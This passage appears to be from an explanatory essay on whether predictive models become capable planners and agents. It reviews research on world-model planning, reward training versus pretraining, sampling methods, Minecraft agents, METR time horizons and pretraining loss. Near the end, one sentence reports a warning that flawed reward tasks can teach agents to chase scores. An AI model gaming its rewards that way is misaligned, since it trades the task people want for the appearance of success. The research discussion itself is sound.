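| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| None (random actions) | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

For near goals, the models that predicted better also planned better. For far goals, the least accurate model planned best by a wide margin. The other two tended to overshoot and left the dot farther from the goal than random actions did. With 150 steps instead of 50, the least accurate model reached 80% of the far goals, while the other two reached 14% and 26%. With the extra steps, Singh's corrected model ended as far from the goal as random actions did, but the released model still ended farther away.

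These results come from one task, with one random seed per model and 50 attempts at each setting. The least accurate model also received one image at a time while the others received three, which Singh notes could explain the difference. Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but didn't test this. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), concludes that the model was already adequate for the far goals and attributes the failures to how the planner scores its options.

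### Which errors matter

Other studies find that a model's prediction error can be a poor guide to how well a planner will choose actions with it. Suppose three movements would leave a robot's hand 5, 3 and 4 centimetres from a cup. One model predicts 15, 13 and 14. It is wrong by 10 centimetres every time, but the planner picks the second movement, which is the best. Another model predicts 5, 4 and 3. It is never wrong by more than a centimetre, but the planner picks the third movement, which is worse than the second.

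Min, Li and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of world models on four tasks in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026). They split prediction error into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that distorted the differences between the actions' results. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences ranked the actions better than correcting only the shared error. Their attempts to train models with this in mind have not clearly improved planning so far.

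An error can also be harmless because it concerns something irrelevant to the task. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested 55 models in a grid world where the researchers knew which features affected the right decision. Planning success correlated weakly with total prediction error (−0.25) but strongly with error about the relevant features (−0.84). Some models whose total errors differed by only 1% had success rates as far apart as 97% and 37%. Changing the task could reverse the models' ranking, because different features then mattered.

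This is a difficulty for any system that learns only to predict. An ordinary prediction loss penalises a mistake about the colour of the wall as much as an equally large mistake about whether the door is locked. Only a goal makes one mistake more important than the other, and the goal may not be set until after training.

Researchers can tell whether a bad plan came from the model's predictions or from the objective used to score them by giving the planner the true outcomes. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) proposes counting a wrong choice as a failure of prediction if the true outcomes would have led to a nearly optimal choice, and as a failure of the objective otherwise. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 16 simulated robot tasks, using the simulator as a perfect predictor. It concludes that the model's predictions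 help a planner only if the target lies near the point where the predicted sequence ends.

### Fifty predictions in a row

To look fifty steps ahead, a typical world model has to make its second prediction from its first, its third from its second, and so on. This is called a *rollout*. If an early error grows by 10% at every step, then after 50 steps it is

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

times as large, so an error of 1 millimetre becomes nearly 12 centimetres. If every prediction also adds a new error of 1 millimetre, the total after 50 predictions is

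(1.1⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 1,164 millimetres,

or more than a metre. But if errors shrink by 10% at each step, as they might for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. How far ahead a planner can usefully look therefore depends on the situation as well as on the model.

An imitator's errors can grow in a similar way, but they happen as it acts, while a planner's rollout errors happen before the robot moves. Replanning from a new image after each action removes the accumulated error and keeps the robot on a good plan. This helps less when the right first action depends on something fifty steps away, because the planner needs an accurate long prediction to choose that action.

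One remedy is to train the model on longer rollouts. Zholus and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. On tasks where the robot could simply keep moving towards the goal, models with lower prediction error planned better. When a kitchen appliance blocked the way, this pattern broke down and smaller models often beat larger ones. The researchers had trained the models to make only two predictions in a row. After further training with ten in a row, the larger models reliably did better, while those with fewer than 300 million parameters left the robot stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. (The further training also used sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not deserve all the credit.)

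In these experiments, more training let the same planner solve tasks that required more foresight. Robots could reach a position once a model's training had used about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They could get round the obstacle once training had used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, but they couldn't push an object towards a target until it had used about 10²². Somebody still had to supply the goal as a picture.

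Another remedy is to predict in larger steps, which Maes and colleagues suggest for planning over longer horizons. If one prediction covers ten actions, fifty actions take five predictions, and an error that grows by 10% with each prediction ends up 1.6 times its original size instead of 117 times. The real gain would be smaller, because the result of ten actions is harder to predict than the result of one. A model that predicts in larger steps could also generate intermediate goals, like the ones V-JEPA 2 was given as pictures.

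A third remedy changes how the planner measures distance. Two embeddings can be close together even when getting from one situation to the other would take many steps or is impossible. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) gives the example of a cup that a robot may knock over. It compares three common ways of preventing collapse and finds that all three mix upright and tipped cups in embedding space, so a planner can mistake knocking the cup over for progress. With goals forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52% of trials with the cup and in 41 to 76% of trials in a task called Cliff.

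A wall could cause the same trouble, since two points on either side of it can be close together but have a long route between them. Singh tested this with 110 pairs of goals, each with one goal in the dot's room and one equally distant but through the door. At first the planner reached 79% of the goals in the same room and 40% of the others. After Singh corrected the scale of the planner's actions, the gap shrank from 39 points to 13. The corrected model showed no detectable gap, but it did badly on both kinds of goal. The size of the effect can apparently depend a lot on the model.

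A learned distance would estimate how many steps it takes to get from one situation to another. The planner could then prefer a position near the door to one that is closer to the goal in a straight line but behind a wall. Like V, the future reward that a monkey learns to expect from a light or a tone, this estimate would let the planner judge an early step without imagining everything that follows.

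### From competence to a world model, but not back

Engineers built a world model into these systems. Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent with broad enough abilities must have one in some form. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate model of how the world responds to its actions.

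The proof relies on offering the agent suitable choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup in 70% of attempts. The robot's goal is either to press a blue button and then succeed in at most k of its next ten attempts, or to press a red button and then succeed in more than k. It can't fail on purpose, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier result. When k is 6, pressing red gives it a 65% chance of meeting the goal, so a competent robot presses red. When k is 7, pressing blue gives it a 62% chance, so it presses blue. An observer who sees this switch can infer a success rate of about 70% without looking inside the robot. More attempts per choice give a more precise estimate.

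The reconstruction requires goals that take several steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which responds only to the present temperature. The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent acquired its model. Training on rewards could produce one as a by-product, and the model need not be a separate part that the agent uses when it plans.

A system can have a good world model without being competent at pursuing goals, and V-JEPA 2 is an example. Before the researchers added a planner, its world model could predict the results of a robot arm's movements, but it never moved the arm. With a planner and a picture of a cup on a plate as its goal, the system tries to put the cup on the plate. If somebody reversed the sign of the planner's cost function, the system would use the same world model to keep the cup away from the plate. More accurate predictions would make it better at either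 task but wouldn't determine which one it pursued.

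## What reinforcement learning adds to large predictors

Before companies offer a large language model as an agent, they train it further, which changes the predictor itself, whereas V-JEPA 2's planner does not. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes two stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict an enormous collection of text and becomes a base model. Developers then use prompts, further training and reinforcement learning to draw out abilities the base model already has.

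Agents that work on a program for hours have been trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what prediction can do alone. Not everyone agrees that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. It created new abilities in programs that taught themselves Go, and many researchers expected it to do the same in language models. If Pachocki is right, a base model already has most of what a long-term plan requires but uses it unreliably. The rival view is that much of the planning comes from the rewards.

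### Rewarding a whole answer

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the kind of reward training developers use for mathematics and programming, in which a program checks the answers. A common version has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its working.
2. The checking program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest.
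3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's own.
4. It makes every token of the above-average answers more likely, and every token of the others less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each correct answer a score of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The 0.75 applies to the whole answer, including an early decision about which method to try, so training reinforces that decision based on the final result. This credit assignment is crude, since a pointless remark in a correct answer gets as much credit as the key step. Whoever wrote the checking program set the goal by deciding which answers count as correct.

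Reward training needs a predictor that already succeeds now and then. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will have at least one success in 57% of its groups of eight, but a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts will have one in fewer than 1%.

### A hundred attempts at the same problem

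Yue and colleagues tested whether rewards add abilities by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then on average

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%. After reward training, it solves the first on 50% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 25%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%, while the trained model's is only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

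The experiments compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reward training. The reward-trained models did better on the first attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%. But with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

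With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number, so the researchers read its working on the hardest problems. In a set of grade-school problems, there were 25 that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The pattern was similar on programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, although the starting models in that comparison were already instruction-tuned.

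Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training makes a model's existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. They found that *distillation*, which trains a model to predict a stronger model's answers, did add new lines of reasoning. That is a point in favour of prediction, but the new reasoning had to come from the stronger model.

Pass@k is a generous test for a base model, since somebody else has to pick the correct answer out of 128. An agent at work also can't always try again, for instance after deleting the wrong files. And the distinction between drawing out an ability and creating one gets blurry as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes ten right decisions, and a base model makes each of them 10% of the time. It gets all ten right with probability

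0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

If reward training raises the chance of getting each of the ten decisions right to 90%, the chance of success becomes 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. The base model could already make each decision correctly some of the time, but it got all ten right too rarely to be useful for the task. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include the right answer. They tested models on questions, not as agents, and they suggest that training with reward over many turns of interaction with an environment might take a model beyond what its base model can do.

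### Better answers without any training

If base models already contain good reasoning, it should be possible to get it out without rewards. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing only how a program picks the model's words. They raise the probability of each complete answer x to a power α and rescale:

new probability of x ∝ p(x)^α.

The chess program that outplayed its demonstrators used a lower temperature, which does the same thing to one choice at a time. Doing it to whole answers has a different effect. Imagine a base model that begins an answer with "Let" 40% of the time and "Clearly" 60% of the time. After "Let" there is only one way it continues, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. After "Clearly" it is equally likely to continue in any of six ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.1. With α = 2, the weights are

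Let: 0.4² = 0.16

Clearly: 6 × 0.1² = 0.06.

The program now begins with "Let" 73% of the time. Sharpening only the first word would have given 31%, since 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the method favours words that lead to a few very likely futures over words that lead to many less likely ones. So information about the later text affects the choice of early words here, without a reward or any change to the network.

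Because there are too many possible answers to list, the program writes part of an answer, rewrites it from some point onwards, and tends to keep the version with the higher probability under the model. After many rounds, Karan and Du's base models matched a leading form of reward training on single attempts and sometimes beat it. The rewriting is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

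The method works only to the extent that likely answers are correct, and on harder problems they often aren't. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of a 4-billion-parameter base model on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On the 2025 problems, the method raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely token scored 13.3%. The method made no difference on 90 older problems. More answers also failed to reach a result (22%, up from 12%) or ended in repetition (13%, up from 7%). Repetitive text is very easy to predict. Here the sampling procedure seeks out predictable text, as lsusr expected a predictive network to do, and some of that text is useless.

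### Longer training and new combinations

Other experiments did find abilities that the starting model lacked. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued reward training for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model had been strong, the trained model solved a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model wasn't a pure predictor of human text, because it had learned from the answers of a reward-trained model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for reward training that presents problems in a planned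 order.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then trained it to apply one operation to the result of another. Training with rewards also made the model better at combining more than two operations, which it had never practised. Training it to predict correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

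This bears on the example of the travellers whose records each covered only half of the route. A network that acts by predicting has trouble joining the halves, but it seems to learn something general about joining from rewards. This may also explain why the studies disagree. Yue and colleagues mostly tested skills that the base models already had whole, while in the tests with invented operations, the models knew the operations separately and had to combine them. Prediction may still be able to teach this, since ordinary text contains far more worked examples of combining skills than the puzzle data did.

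### Diamonds in Minecraft

An older experiment came closer to separating the two kinds of training. In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted a network to learn the game Minecraft from online videos, which don't record the players' key presses. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged the keys, and trained one network to infer the keys from the video. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, from which a second network learned to predict the player's next action. They also trained some copies of the second network further on videos of the opening minutes of the game, and some with rewards.

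| Training before rewards | Without rewards | With rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random actions | Hardly any progress; never learned to collect wood reliably |
| Prediction of online players | Fells trees and sometimes builds a crafting table | Mines iron ore and builds furnaces |
| The same, then videos of the opening minutes | Makes stone tools | Makes a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute games |

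In Minecraft, a good player needs about 50 seconds and 1,000 actions to make a crafting table, and more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions to make a diamond pickaxe. Imitation therefore produced coherent behaviour over roughly a thousand actions. Training with rewards extended this to much longer sequences, but only for networks that had first learned to imitate people. An untrained network pressed keys at random, which almost never fells a tree, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

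The researchers did a good deal of the planning, though, by rewarding the agent for each item on the way to the pickaxe, which in effect gave it a list of intermediate goals. Reinforcement learning can also succeed from scratch. DreamerV3, the reinforcement learner that AXIOM was compared with, later learned to collect diamonds without human data by practising inside a learned world model. It too received a reward for each milestone, and its designers made blocks easier to break.

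### Tasks that take a person all day

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form of this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

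1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the chance is 50%, and h is the model's *time horizon*. With b = 1 and h = 60 minutes, the model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The times are always human times, and a model may need much less.

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post about METR's method.

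| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | None |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | Instructions and human feedback |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Instructions and human feedback |
| o1 | 40 minutes | Heavy reward training for reasoning |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | Heavy reward training for reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Heavy reward training for reasoning |

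GPT-2, the only pure predictor in the table, reached two seconds. It was also much smaller than today's models, so the table can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

The highest figures are very uncertain because, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, even the updated collection has few tasks that the newest models fail. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a later figure of 16 hours for Claude Mythos but objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that every task can be scored by a program and none involves dealing with other agents.

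Agents seem to do less well on real work than on the benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that agents inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Even so, no base model has been shown to come close to this.

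*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, credits reinforcement learning with the faster growth since 2024 in the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is more cautious about the cause, because models also began to write out long chains of reasoning and use more computing power per answer at about the same time. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on programming tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks of this kind. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills developers reward, though a single measure is weak evidence.

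### Carrying out somebody else's plan

A long task can fail because the agent chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the second kind of failure in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which also supplied the calculations relating accuracy per step to task length. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to every word. On each turn, the model received a few words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total, which required no planning and no information beyond what it had been given.

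Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even where smaller ones were just as good at a single step. But without written reasoning, even a model with 32 billion parameters was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.

Errors accumulated faster than they would have at a constant error rate. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another, and larger models were no less prone to this. We would expect this of a good predictor, since a page with six wrong sums probably has a seventh, whereas somebody who wanted the right total would take the six mistakes as a reason to be careful.

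Models that reasoned in writing before each answer hardly showed the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reward training had shifted these models from continuing the record towards getting the task right, but they also note that the earlier reasoning was no longer in the record, which may have helped. GPT-5, the best of these models, carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go, and Claude Sonnet 4 carried out about 430. All the models tested had some training after pretraining, so the experiment compares degrees of such training and provides little evidence about a model with only pretraining.

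### Similar predictors, very different agents

Companies rarely publish how well their base models predict, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports *log-perplexity*, the average loss per token, on part of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose from e^−0.99 = 37% to e^−0.76 = 47%.

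*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to AI's help. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more mundane explanation that may well be right, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research produced results all at once.

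The flat stretch before 2026 is more informative about agency than the steep one after it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ on this measure. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Better prediction can't account for much of that increase, at least as far as this measure captures prediction.

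Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a general index of capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
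|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI didn't train as a reasoning model, predicts better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. So both prediction and reward training matter, and a lower loss seems to guarantee a minimum level of ability without limiting how high it can go. GPT-4o had also received some reward training, so the table compares less of it with more.

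Better prediction still matters for long tasks. If a model's loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 per token, a 100-token passage that people wrote becomes e^(100 × 0.15), or about 3.3 million, times as likely under the model. The improved model produces good continuations more often, so reward training has more successes to reinforce. OpenAI's mathematical results may be an example, as they came after an improvement in the base model. But Mowshowitz doubts that the timing shows what caused them, because everything else was improving too.

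Rewards are also a new source of goals, some of them unintended. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the same post, Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining could push developers towards heavier reward training, in which flawed tasks can teach agents to chase scores. A base model has no score to chase, though it can imitate people who chase scores.

### Testing a base model as an agent

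Few researchers have run large base models as agents without further training. The best early example is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which used PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. The prompt contained one or two worked examples in which a person alternated between writing short thoughts and taking actions, and the model continued in the same way. In a text game about household chores, some of which take an expert more than 50 steps, the model completed 71% of tasks with the best prompt, compared with 37% for an imitation policy trained for the game. On a simulated shopping site, it bought a suitable product 40% of the time, compared with about 29% for methods trained on the site.

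A pure predictor can thus act coherently for dozens of steps. A person had done part of the planning, though, because the instructions supplied the goal and the examples showed how to break up a task. Written thoughts helped a lot in the household game, where the model completed only 45% of tasks with the best prompt that left them out.

To isolate what prediction contributes, researchers would have to start from one base model and compare four agents:

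- the base model itself, with a few examples in its prompt
- a copy trained further to predict human demonstrations
- a copy trained with rewards
- a network of the same design trained with the same rewards but without pretraining

All four agents would get the same tools, space for written notes and one attempt at each task, with tasks lasting from minutes to days. Comparing the first and third agents would show how much training with rewards adds to a predictor. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much pretraining adds to training with rewards. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the first agent's time horizon keeps growing with scale or levels off while the third agent's continues to rise.

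Task length alone wouldn't show whether any of the agents was pursuing a result. To test this, the researchers could adapt the maze experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a useless key. Halfway through a task, they would make the result worthless or a tool useless, and check that the agent had received information about the change. A base model that continues a familiar kind of record should be slower to change course than one that uses its predictions to choose actions.

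The training text is the hardest part to control. Recent collections contain a great deal of writing by reward-trained models, including records of agents at work, and a network that predicts those records learns indirectly from the rewards used to train those models. Using only text from before 2022 would avoid most of this, but that text doesn't cover many of the tools the base model would have to use.
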